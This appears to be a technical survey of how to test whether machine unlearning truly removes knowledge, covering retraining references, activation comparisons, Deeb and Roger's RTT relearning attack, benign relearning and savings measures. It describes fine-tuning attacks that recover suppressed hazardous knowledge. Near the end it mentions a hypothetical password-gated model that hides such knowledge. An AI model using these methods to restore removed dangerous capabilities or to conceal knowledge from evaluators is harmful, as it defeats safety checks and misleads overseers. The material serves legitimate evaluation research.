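A developer who wants to remove a list of images from a model knows exactly what to leave out when retraining. Removing "knowledge of how to make a bioweapon" is less well defined. It is hard to say where dangerous knowledge ends and ordinary biology begins, and harder still to find every document from which the model learned something dangerous. Siddiqui and colleagues avoided language models partly for this reason.

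Triantafillou and colleagues think the field has been using *unlearning* for two different goals. They propose the term *untraining* for removing the influence of the examples listed for removal, and would reserve *unlearning* for removing the whole concept those examples represent. The reference point for untraining is a model retrained without the listed examples, and for unlearning it is a model retrained without S_full, the complete set of training examples that express the concept.

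The choice of which data to leave out can change whether an unlearned model passes the test. Suppose a developer lists 1,000 papers about a pathogen as the forget set, but the training data also include textbooks and reviews that cover the same material. A model retrained without the papers will still know most of that material. An unlearned model that has only hidden its knowledge could then relearn everything and still score no higher than the retrained model. If the forget set was never in the training data, retraining without it would reproduce the original model, so the original model would pass without any unlearning.

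If the reference model still contains some of the knowledge, the test is too easy to pass. An unlearned model that gains more than this reference still shows evidence of latent knowledge, but matching the reference is not evidence that the knowledge was removed.

Using S_full would solve this problem if anyone could identify S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that identifying it may be impossible in practice, and that some capabilities have no natural S_full, such as edge detection, which a vision model learns from practically every image. For hazardous knowledge in language models, the closest available approximation is a model pretrained on filtered data.

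### Cheaper references

One way to avoid retraining is to add the forget data last. The model from before that final stage was not trained on that data, so it can serve as the reference. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3 8B, which correctly answered 65% of their questions about 50 real people and other entities. They then trained it on 3,000 passages containing false facts, such as Nelson Mandela being born in the United States, and tried to make it unlearn them.

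Gradient ascent removed many of the false answers but did not restore the true ones, while methods based on preference optimisation often restored them. Without the original model for comparison, both kinds of method might have looked successful, since both stopped the model from repeating the false facts. TOFU's invented authors allow the same kind of design, and Lanyon and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on them in only about ten minutes.

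An experiment that adds the forget data last may misjudge how the same unlearning method would work on older knowledge, because recently learned data may behave differently from data that a model saw throughout pretraining. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then tried to unlearn the one that had taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusal data had come first, but by only 2.9 when they had come last. Unlearning was usually slowest when the forget data were the most recent.

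Yu and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that some methods cannot reliably reach the reference at all. Take two models trained on the same datasets in opposite orders, and let Δ₀ be the difference between their weights. After t steps of gradient ascent on the same forget set, the difference is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ · Δ₀,

where I is the identity matrix and M depends on the forget-set inputs and the step size. In the directions that the forget set covers, the difference grows exponentially, so the two models cannot both stay close to one retrained reference. The proof does not cover methods that also use the retain set. It limits what gradient ascent can achieve, but the reference remains usable as a yardstick if it goes through the same stages in the same order as the original model.

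Another approach is to predict what the reference would answer without training it. *Data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's output. Georgiev and colleagues train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula that gives training example i a contribution βᵢ(x) to the output on input x. The predicted output of the reference is then

original output on x − the sum of βᵢ(x) over the forget set.

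If the original model favours the right label for an image by a margin of 5, and the three images in the forget set contributed 2, 0.5 and 0.5 of that margin, the formula predicts a margin of 2 for the retrained reference. In tests on small image classifiers, the predictions closely matched the outputs of actual retrained models. Georgiev and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model to reproduce the predicted outputs. However, matching outputs does not ensure that a model will relearn like the reference.

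Fitting the formula required 1,000 to 40,000 retrained models, which makes sense only if the developer expects many deletion requests. A faster approximation called TRAK cut the computation by a factor of 1,000 but was less accurate. Georgiev and colleagues say that keeping the computation manageable for language models would require further techniques.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the contributions from a single training run. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and works out how the final output would change if each weight changed slightly, tracing the effect back through all of training. Adding up these effects for the forget set predicts how the output would change if all the set's weights fell to zero. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that the calculation takes about as much compute as training, but can then predict how removing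 any subset of the data would affect that output. A developer could therefore estimate many references with roughly the compute needed for one.

These predictions describe the reference model before an attack, but the criterion for relearning depends on its score after the attack. An evaluator could in principle treat training and the attack as one procedure and predict the final result, but would first have to show that the predictions stay accurate when the attack is included.

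### Comparing activations with the reference

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that two models can give identical answers while processing the inputs differently. If a model's last layer multiplies its activations h by a matrix W, and z is a nonzero vector for which Wz = 0, then W(h + z) = Wh. Adding z to the activations for every forget-set image leaves the output unchanged but distinguishes those images from the rest. They therefore propose comparing a model's activations with those of several retrained reference models.

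They use *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which first computes how similar each model's activations are for every pair of images, then measures how well the two models' sets of similarities agree. A score of 1 means that they agree perfectly. The order of the neurons doesn't affect the score, which avoids the problem with comparing weights directly.

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) had already used CKA on networks trained on 1.28 million images. After 100 of the 1,000 classes were unlearned, every unlearned model tested was still more similar to the original than to the retrained reference, even when its accuracy was close to the reference's.

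To allow for random variation, Yong and colleagues trained ten reference models on CIFAR-10 without one class and compared them with each other, which gave a normal range of 0.777 to 0.836 for the forgotten class. They resampled the ten models 10,000 times to see how much this range depended on the particular models used. If a new model fell outside the range in at least 95% of the resamples, they counted it as inconsistent with retraining. An extra retrained model, included as a check, fell inside almost every time. The models produced by all seven unlearning methods fell outside, even though five of them had exactly zero accuracy on the forgotten class. Yong and colleagues stress that falling inside the range does not prove that a model forgot anything, because the test may have missed the difference.

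They also fine-tuned some of the models on five images from the forgotten class and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on it.

| Model | CKA with the references | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained references | 0.800 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 |
| SSD | 0.603 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0 of 3 | Not reached |

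SSD and POUR-D relearned the class faster than any of the references and kept more of their accuracy on other classes, as expected if they had latent knowledge of it. SCRUB relearned even faster, but its accuracy on every other class fell to zero, so it may have just learned to give every input the same label. Amnesiac had by far the lowest similarity to the references and never relearned the class. Unusual activations show that a model differs from a retrained one, but the difference may come from damage rather than memory. The method also takes at least as much compute as the original criterion, since it needs a set of retrained models.

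## Testing on facts the attacker never supplies

Retraining a large language model to get a reference is usually too expensive, so many evaluators fine-tune the unlearned model and see how much its score rises. Feng and colleagues object that this can put new information into the model, so the evaluator may be teaching it the facts that the unlearning method had removed. They propose *minimal information injection*, the principle that an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible.

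One way to follow the principle is to keep the attack small, as Łucki and colleagues did by using five unrelated samples. But a small attack may be too weak to bring back knowledge that is still there. Deeb and Roger used a much larger attack, training the model on hundreds of the removed facts and testing it only on other removed facts that nobody could infer from the ones supplied. The attack can then inject a lot of information, as long as none of it helps with the test.

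### Retraining on T

Deeb and Roger call their attack *retraining on T*, or RTT. The whole evaluation has five steps:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that are independent of one another. Someone who had all but one of them, along with the rest of the training data, should still have no realistic way to guess the missing one.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of the facts.
3. Split the facts at random into a training set, T, and a validation set, V.
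4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Test it on V.

For example, two of their facts are that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Suppose the first fact is in T and the second is in V. Learning when Juan Carlos became king doesn't help a model work out when Pac-Man came out. But if the unlearning method had only trained the model to avoid giving the right year for historical events, training on the facts in T could undo that habit, and the model would then give the right year for Pac-Man too.

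If the facts in T and V are independent, the data processing inequality implies that training on T adds no information about V. Any knowledge of V that the model shows after the attack must therefore already have been in its weights.

In their formal version, an attacker looks for the most effective attack on a given unlearning method, and the developer looks for the method that makes even that attack fail. The developer's goal is

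min over methods, max over attacks, of the average accuracy on V after an attack that uses T,

where the average is over different random splits. RTT is only one possible attack. Its result is therefore a lower limit on what the best attacker could recover.

### The datasets and the attack

Deeb and Roger tested four sets of facts, mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters.

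| Dataset | Facts | How the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Questions from a broad test of general knowledge | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, without near-duplicates | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of people with randomly generated names | Fine-tuning |

They divided each dataset into splits of 157 questions. Four splits (628 questions) made up T, and one made up V. For MMLU, they first sorted the test's 58 subjects into ten categories with little in common. They used four categories for T, one for V and the other five as the retain set, so the attacker trained on some categories and had to recover facts from another.

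WMDP needed the most preparation. Some of its questions test a skill, such as predicting the output of a piece of code, and many of those follow the same template. Others are near-copies, such as two questions that both ask what "grunts" are in the hacking tool Covenant. Deeb and Roger removed skill questions by searching for keywords, then discarded questions that a text-similarity model rated as too close to another. This left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Most of the discarded questions were probably usable, but the strict filter made it less likely that T would contain information that answers questions in V.

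The three main unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and *random incorrect answer* (RIA). RIA turns each wrong option of a multiple-choice question into a statement and trains the model on those statements. For all three, the researchers presented the facts as ordinary sentences during unlearning but attacked and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. They changed the format because a method that only made the model worse at answering one kind of question would not have removed the fact. They also limited the unlearning strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

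The attack made six passes over T. The score for each V is the best accuracy across six learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. The final figure is the average score for two choices of V. With 314 test questions in all, the margin of error is at most about 5.5 percentage points either way.

### Recovery of pretrained facts

Gradient difference and RMU greatly reduced accuracy on the three pretrained datasets, and RIA reduced it somewhat less. RTT then brought it back close to its original level in every case. Deeb and Roger summarise the results with a *recovery rate*:

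recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after RTT.

The original model goes through the attack too, so practice with the question format raises both models' accuracy. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on every pretrained dataset. The attack also recovered most of the accuracy lost by the copy of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released after applying RMU.

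To test whether the methods failed because they also had to protect the model's other knowledge, Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years dataset with increasing strength, until accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25%, the level of random guessing. RTT still restored high accuracy on V. The attack often worked even when the loss had no retain term. An unlearning method can apparently wreck a model's general ability and still leave the target facts in its weights.

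Some newer methods resist the attack better. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), RTT on cybersecurity questions brought accuracy back to 54.6% after RMU but only 31.6% after the paper's most resistant combination of techniques. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) also tests on topics that the attacker doesn't supply, and reports 5% accuracy after 200 steps of relearning and 15% after 1,000.

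### Facts added by fine-tuning

Llama 3 8B could not have already learned the birth years in Random Birthdays, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned the model on them, then applied the same unlearning methods and the same attack. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and RIA.

Those low rates mean that the attack recovered very little knowledge at most. A ratio below 0.35 means that the unlearned model answered fewer than 35% of the questions in V correctly, because no model can score above 100%. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same kind of training.

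Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that fine-tuned knowledge is easier to suppress than knowledge from pretraining, in this case in models that process both images and text. It compared real faces and landmarks, which the models had learned in pretraining, with invented ones, which they had learned in fine-tuning. Under negative preference optimisation with identical settings, performance on the invented examples dropped sharply within the first pass over the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly.

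Facts learned in a final round of fine-tuning should be easier to remove than facts scattered through pretraining. The model's weights from before that round lack the fine-tuned facts and still contain everything else, so an unlearning method only has to return the model to that earlier state. No such earlier model exists for facts scattered through pretraining. Chew and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, removing pretrained knowledge always makes the model somewhat worse at other things. However, they did not try to recover the knowledge after unlearning, so their experiment shows that fine-tuned knowledge is easier to suppress but not that it is gone.

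This matters for benchmarks built on invented facts, such as TOFU, because a method could do well on them and still fail on hazardous knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger warn about this, but they used only one fine-tuned dataset, and some of the difference may be specific to birthdays.

An error in an early version of their paper shows how fragile such a result can be. The random name generator had produced a few names more than once, with different birth years, and RTT recovered the unlearned information. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers replaced them with unique ones, and RTT could no longer recover most of the information for gradient difference and RIA. It is unclear why a few duplicates made so much difference, since a second birth year doesn't give away the first.

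### Checking the test itself

RTT could mislead an evaluator in two ways. Training on T might improve answers to V even in a model that contains no knowledge of either, or it might fail to recover facts that the model certainly contains. Deeb and Roger tested both possibilities.

For the first, they ran RTT on a copy of Llama 3 8B that had never learned the random birthdays. They didn't need to retrain a model for this because they had invented the birthdays themselves. The model reached 31.2% at best, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of that gap may be luck, since 31.2% was the best of several results. In any case, the model learned very little about V from T.

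The same check was not possible on Years, MMLU or WMDP-Deduped, because Llama 3 8B had learned those facts in pretraining. For these datasets, the claim that T doesn't reveal V depends on how the datasets were built. The claim is very plausible for the dates of unrelated events. It is somewhat less certain for WMDP, because a similarity filter can miss questions that use different words but depend on the same background knowledge.

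To test whether RTT can recover well-hidden facts, researchers built a model that hid some people's birthdays but not others'. A model that refuses to discuss any birthday is easy to attack, since training on a few birthdays may remove the refusal entirely. Hiding only certain people's birthdays requires something more specific, which might be harder to undo.

They first trained the model on the birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, so all the new information went into the first half. Accuracy reached 98%. They then froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second half only. The retain set consisted of other random birthdays, which trained the model to suppress particular people's birth years while still answering questions about everyone else's. Accuracy was then 35% on the forget set and 82% on the retain set.

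Unlearning had not touched the first half, so the facts must still have been in the weights. RTT quickly raised accuracy on the forget set from 35% to 83%. This is good evidence that the attack can expose selectively hidden facts, although Deeb and Roger are unsure how well the result applies to hiding that arises naturally. Accuracy stayed 15 points below the original 98%, so RTT may not recover all the information even when all of it is present.

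### Calculating a recovery rate

The plain recovery rate counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. Suppose the original model scores 70% on V after RTT, the unlearned model 62%, and a never-trained model 31%. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%.

| What the calculation subtracts | Calculation | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 ÷ 70 | 0.89 |
| Chance | (62 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25) | 0.82 |
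| The never-trained score | (62 − 31) ÷ (70 − 31) | 0.79 |

In this example, the correction changes the number but not the conclusion, because the unlearned model clearly has most of the knowledge. The correction matters far more when recovery is low. A model with no knowledge of V would score about 31% after RTT, so its plain recovery rate would be 31 ÷ 70, or 0.44, which a reader might take to mean that unlearning had left almost half of the knowledge behind. Subtracting the never-trained score brings the rate to zero.

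The never-trained score is a better baseline than chance because it includes whatever a model learns about the test from T, which can add much more than six points. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP biology. If T and V shared the pattern that makes this work, fine-tuning on T could teach any model to exploit it. With a never-trained score of 46% instead of 31%, the same results would give (62 − 46) ÷ (70 − 46), or 0.67. Putting the original model through RTT does not correct for this, because the shortcut adds to both the top and the bottom of the plain ratio and pushes it towards 1.

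Subtraction relies on the never-trained model learning as much from T as the other models do, which may be false if it is smaller or less capable. The corrected rate also becomes unstable when the original model barely outperforms the never-trained one. If they score 34% and 31%, a one-point error in the unlearned model's score changes the rate by 0.33.

### When the supplied facts give away the others

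High recovery shows that the model retained knowledge, but only if T does not reveal V. Phi-1.5, for example, improved on questions about TOFU authors it had never seen. If an evaluator had used those questions on an unlearned model without a never-exposed model for comparison, the improvement would have looked like recovered memory.

Feng and colleagues blame spurious patterns, but the dataset's structure may also contribute, because it contains ten questions about each author. If the split separated questions but not authors, the model could have been trained on one fact about a person and tested on another. An author's birthplace, for example, can be a clue to the language they write in. Splitting by person avoids this, and Random Birthdays does so because it has only one fact for each name.

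In some kinds of data, facts necessarily depend on one another. A *knowledge graph*, for example, records facts as links between entities, such as "Paris – capital of – France". *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) studied what happens to deleted facts when users keep training a knowledge-graph model on new, true ones. A model retrained without the deleted facts can infer some of them from the rest of the graph, so its score on them rises during further training even though it has no stored knowledge of them to recover.

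They deal with this by giving the unlearned model and the retrained reference exactly the same further training, then comparing the changes:

leakage = rise in the unlearned model's score − rise in the retrained reference's score.

For example, if the unlearned model's score rises from 10 to 30 and the reference's from 8 to 15, leakage is 20 − 7 = 13, and the seven points that both gained count as inference. In one experiment, the unlearning method GraphDPO made the deleted facts look almost as forgotten as in the retrained reference. Further training then raised the unlearned model's score by about as much as GraphDPO had lowered it, on top of the reference's gain.

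This calculation makes the test usable when T reveals something about V, but it again requires a retrained model. Independent facts avoid that requirement because the retrained model's expected gain on them is close to zero.

### Why low recovery doesn't prove removal

If RTT recovers nothing, the facts may be gone, or the attack may have been too weak or of the wrong kind. Training on T helps recover V only if the same mechanism hides both. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the network would keep V inaccessible even after the attack had exposed T.

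An evaluator who uses a less effective training format can also underestimate how much knowledge a model has retained. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model on multiple-choice biology questions and another on biology papers, then fine-tuned each on retain data in both formats. Recovery tended to take fewer samples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. Deeb and Roger compared several ways of calculating the loss on T and found that training on the question, answer letter and answer text together recovered the most knowledge.

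Some methods aim to make fine-tuning itself difficult, so a model can seem to lack knowledge when it is only slow to learn. Deeb and Roger tried RTT on one of these methods, RepNoise. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, an online post about this kind of evaluation, considers what would follow if someone made a model truly resistant to fine-tuning. The developer could train it to "forget" hazardous information on most prompts but remember it when the prompt contains a password. People without the password could not extract the information, even with full access to the weights, and RTT would indicate that the information was gone even though the model still held it. The post considers good resistance to a well-resourced attacker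 hopeless, and this is why RTT is informative.

So high recovery on V is strong evidence of latent knowledge if there is also evidence that T doesn't help a never-trained model. Low recovery is better evidence that the knowledge is absent when evaluators have tried more attacks, but an attack nobody has tried might still recover it.

### Benign relearning

RTT gives the attacker a large share of the facts the developer wanted to remove. Other researchers have asked how much an attacker can recover with text that is easier to obtain. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *benign relearning* for fine-tuning on text that may be related to the removed material but does not contain the answers to the test questions.

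In one experiment, researchers made a model unlearn text about Harry Potter, then fine-tuned it on part of the same text, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". Before the fine-tuning, the unlearned model answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. Afterward, it answered "Hermione Granger". After light unlearning, attacks like this recovered the missing name more than 70% of the time, but longer unlearning made recovery harder.

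They also tested hazardous knowledge. They chose 15 WMDP questions, found related public articles, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background that did not answer any test question. Another language model then graded answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. In one set of tests, Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 originally, 1.67 after gradient ascent and 5.2 after fine-tuning on the background paragraphs.

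This is weaker evidence of retained facts than RTT provides. The unlearned model's answers could be badly garbled, so its grade may have risen partly because it could write readable prose again. Training on background text can also help a model infer answers, since the answers to biology questions are less independent of one another than random birthdays are.

A simpler experiment by the same group isolates the effect better. They trained Llama-2-7B on lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared several times, made it unlearn them, and then fine-tuned it on pieces of the lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the model went back to writing "Mark" after "Anthony" in all 100 tests. With five appearances it did so in 97%, with three in 23%, and with one it never did. Since the fine-tuning text never contained "Mark", the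 link between the two names must have survived unlearning, and it survived better when the original training had repeated it more often.

Hu and colleagues then varied the fine-tuning text. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, while a list of women's names did so 20% of the time and gibberish 9%. They concluded that an attack works better when its text is related to the removed material.

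But general text can also restore accuracy if there is enough of it. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology from 66.3% to 14.6%, and 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary web text brought it back to 65.7%. In most of the experiments on unlearning biology from Wikipedia, 100 steps were enough for a full recovery. A general sample of web pages is very unlikely to teach a model the answers to so many specialised questions that quickly.

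### Sentence structure matters more than topic

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used BLUR to re-examine what makes a text effective. BLUR is a benchmark that sorts fine-tuning text by how closely its topic matches the removed material, and the BLUR paper had reported that closer topics brought back more knowledge. But the groups of text differed in size, so one pass through a larger group also meant more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every group the same number of steps and recorded the best result along the way, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter tests, "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin-like filler text, worked about as well as passages about Harry.

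They then tested the effects of topic and sentence structure separately, using the invented authors in TOFU. They took a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned all 200 authors and made it unlearn ten. The test asked for authors' full names, for instance that of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date in 1956. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the same authors. Another asked for different authors' full names in almost the same words as the test.

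To measure how alike two sentences are, they counted the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other:

similarity = 1 − number of changes ÷ length of the longer sentence.

For example, "cat" becomes "cart" with one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

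Fine-tuning on similarly worded questions about different authors brought back more names than fine-tuning on questions about the same authors. This held for all three unlearning methods tested, which were gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and SCRUB. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the questions about different authors restored forgotten names within a few steps of fine-tuning, while the questions about the same authors recovered none even after many.

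The set about the same authors contains their names, and one of its answers even states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which is most of what the test question asks for. By the strict information-theoretic standard, that text gives away part of the answer. Yet when Yoon and colleagues took a model retrained without the ten authors and fine-tuned it on either set, it named none of them at any point in 47 steps. Language models often fail to reverse a fact, so training one on where a person was born doesn't necessarily teach it who was born there. The retrained model was therefore a necessary control, since reading the text would have suggested that it taught the answers, when in practice it did not.

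Yoon and colleagues explain the effect by splitting each answer into the *template*, which is standard wording such as "The full name of the author is", and the *keywords*, which are the name itself. They divided the model's average loss on the template by its average loss on the keywords. This ratio kept rising during unlearning, so the method was suppressing the template more than the name. Fine-tuning on the same wording about other people restored the template and, with it, the name.

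If that is right, a developer should vary the wording before unlearning. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in many forms, which lowered their average similarity to the attack questions to 0.22. The ratio then settled near 1, and after 50 steps of unlearning the attack no longer recovered any names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, averaging 0.31 on the retain set instead of 0.16. The new wording may have removed the names more thoroughly, or it may just have left this attack without a template to restore.

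Deeb and Roger's results suggest that varied wording is not enough for pretrained facts. Deeb and Roger used several rewordings of each fact for unlearning, and RTT still recovered at least 88%. Varied wording might help explain why their random birthdays stayed hidden after gradient difference, while TOFU's names, which the model had also learned in fine-tuning, came back after gradient ascent. This is only a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways, including the models, datasets and scoring.

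The finding also supports the design of RTT, in which T and V share the same question format. An evaluator who chose fine-tuning text only by topic could easily miss knowledge the model still has. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models can screen the training data for hazardous subjects, but Yoon and colleagues point out that harmless questions that copy the structure of the forgotten ones are much harder to catch.

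## Relearning speed as evidence of retained knowledge

An evaluator can also train the model on the facts that unlearning should have removed and measure how quickly it learns them. Two models may reach the same score by the end of the attack, but one that still has a trace of the facts should reach it in fewer steps.

### The saving of work

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used relearning speed to measure memory in *Memory* (1885). He wanted to know how much remains of something a person has apparently forgotten, so he relearned material and compared the effort with that of learning it from scratch. He repeated rows of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite each row twice without a mistake, waited between 19 minutes and 31 days, and relearned the rows to the same standard. Relearning took 58% less time than the original learning after 19 minutes, about a third less after a day,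 and about a fifth less after a month. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment, for which Dros spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists, and got similar results.

Psychologists call the measure *savings*. For a neural network, the natural unit is the training step:

savings = (steps for first learning − steps for relearning) ÷ steps for first learning.

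If first learning takes 400 steps and relearning takes 100, savings are (400 − 100) ÷ 400 = 0.75, or 75%. Savings of zero mean the earlier learning doesn't help, and savings of 1 mean the model already meets the standard before relearning. A negative value means relearning is slower than first learning.

### Old associations in a small network

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, studied a related effect in a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. They trained it to associate 100 random ten-bit strings with 100 other random strings. Then they trained it on five new associations, which damaged the old ones, and retrained it on 50 of the original 100. Early in retraining, the other 50 improved almost as much as the 50 it was retrained on. The result held even when they retrained it on only ten.

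Their explanation starts with a network that has only two weights and one output. On a graph of the weights, the combinations that give the right answer for one association form a line. A second association gives another line, and only the point where the lines cross satisfies both. Moving the weights a fixed distance from that point in a random direction puts them somewhere on a circle around it. Retraining on the first association then moves them straight towards the first line. Unless the lines cross at right angles, this also brings the weights closer to the second line from more than half of the points on the circle.

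In larger networks, these small benefits add up. For random inputs of zeros and ones, Hinton and Plaut calculated that retraining on one association improves another by 0.25 of what direct retraining would achieve, on average. If the network retrains on 50 associations, an association outside that group gets 0.25 from each of the 50. One inside it gets 1 from itself and 0.25 from each of the other 49. The ratio between them is

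(50 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94.

This agreed well with their simulations of networks without hidden units. The ratio applies only to the very start of retraining, and the benefit shrinks as retraining continues.

Because the associations were random, the 50 in the retraining set contained no information about the others. Hinton and Plaut concluded that the benefit depends on starting from a point that has a special relationship to the old solution. Deeb and Roger's test with held-out facts uses much the same reasoning. The geometry may also explain why relearning can be so fast, since each training step on an old association moves the weights back towards values that worked for all of them.

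Hinton and Plaut credit Hinton and Sejnowski (1986) with first observing the effect. *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) later introduced a way to measure it. A network partly forgets two sets of associations and then relearns one of them, and the resulting fall in error on the other set is the "free lunch".

### How the threshold changes the result

Relearning time depends on the target accuracy the evaluator chooses. Suppose the 400 and 100 steps above are the times needed to reach 60% accuracy, and that reaching 80% takes the first learner 1,000 steps and the relearner 700. The relearner is 300 steps ahead in both cases, but savings fall from 75% to 30%. An evaluator could therefore make the same model appear to have kept most of its knowledge or rather little of it by changing the target.

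Under certain conditions the threshold shouldn't matter. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, assume that memory strength grows in proportion to learning time. If it takes L seconds to learn a list and a fraction f of the memory survives, relearning has to replace only the rest, which takes (1 − f) · L seconds. Savings are then

(L − (1 − f) · L) ÷ L = f,

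regardless of L. The assumption seems reasonable for Ebbinghaus's own data. A prediction based on it, with no fitted parameters, explained 99.75% of the variance in one set of his relearning times.

But the proof also assumes that the learner reached the same standard the first time. This does not hold for an evaluator who attacks an unlearned model, because raising the threshold does not change whatever knowledge is left in the weights. A higher threshold then adds the same number of steps to both training times and lowers savings, as in the example. Accuracy in neural networks also rarely rises in a straight line, which makes savings figures even harder to compare.

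The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines *relearn time* as the number of passes over the removed data that an unlearned model needs to regain its original accuracy. It cites a finding by Chundawat and colleagues that a model can regain much of its accuracy quickly and then take very long to recover the rest. Such a model would appear to have forgotten almost everything if the threshold were full recovery. Chundawat and colleagues instead stop counting once accuracy is within a chosen margin of the original.

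In psychology, Murre and Chessa similarly note that savings can be unreliable when people have to learn a list perfectly, and that a standard of 80% or 50% correct helps. For a language model, the safest approach is probably to choose the threshold before the test and publish the whole learning curve, so readers can see whether another threshold would have changed the result. Steps are also a better unit than seconds, which depend on the hardware. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) says that timing relearning in seconds gives little insight into how the model learns.

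### Why relearning time needs a baseline

Ebbinghaus knew how long first learning took because he had timed it. Nobody has that measurement for a fact that a language model learned in pretraining, where the fact may have appeared in several documents among billions of others. The evaluator has to get it by running the same fine-tuning on a model that was never trained on the fact, or by fine-tuning the original model on a fact it never learned.

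A relearning time is very weak evidence unless we know how long a never-trained model takes to learn the same material. Relearning in 100 steps is strong evidence of memory if a never-trained model needs 400, but no evidence if it also needs 100. A time that looks slow can still be evidence of memory. In the experiment by Yong and colleagues, for example, the SSD model needed 25 to 35 passes, but the retrained references that succeeded needed 44 to 48, which puts savings between 20% and 48%.

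Chundawat and colleagues build the comparison into a measure called the *Anamnesis Index*, which *CovarNav* (2023) uses to test its own unlearning method:

Anamnesis Index = steps for the unlearned model ÷ steps for a model trained from scratch without the forget set.

With 100 and 400 steps, the index is 0.25. If the time for first learning is measured on the never-trained model, savings equal 1 minus the index. The goal is an index near 1, and a much lower one suggests that information remains. *CovarNav* also warns about values well above 1, which may mean that unlearning changed the network so much that an observer could detect the unlearning. The model may also have become worse at learning in general, in which case slow relearning is weak evidence about what it remembers.

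The baseline network also has to be comparably good at learning new tasks. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, trained an image network on ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a red object. They added one question at a time and kept training the network on the old ones too, until it was 95% accurate on all of them. Each time the network returned to an old question, it needed less training than before, as one would expect from savings. But from the third question onwards, it also learned new questions faster and faster. Someone who compared its relearning time with the time a newly initialised network took to learn the same question would have mistaken some of this general improvement for memory of that question.

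Ebbinghaus spent a long time learning and relearning lists before he began recording results, because people get better at memorizing with practice. General training can likewise help a language model learn faster, so the baseline model needs similar general training but no exposure to the facts in question. A network with random weights is a poor baseline because it hasn't learned to process language. Even two well-trained models may start the attack with different scores, so one may have to improve more than the other to reach the same score.

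### A secret that returned in one step

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) argue that a secret which comes back after a single gradient step was never removed. They trained a very small language model, with about 810,000 weights, to complete a prompt with a secret string. They then edited the model so that it stopped giving the secret, and fine-tuned it on the secret until it assigned the string a probability above 0.9. The fine-tuning took one step after an edit to the value matrices, which are part of the model's attention mechanism, and two or three steps after edits to other parts.

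The test doesn't include a model that had never learned the secret, so it can't show how much the earlier training sped up relearning. A model this small might memorise one short string within a few steps even if it had never seen it. Savings would be zero if a never-taught model also needed one step, and 98% if it needed 50.

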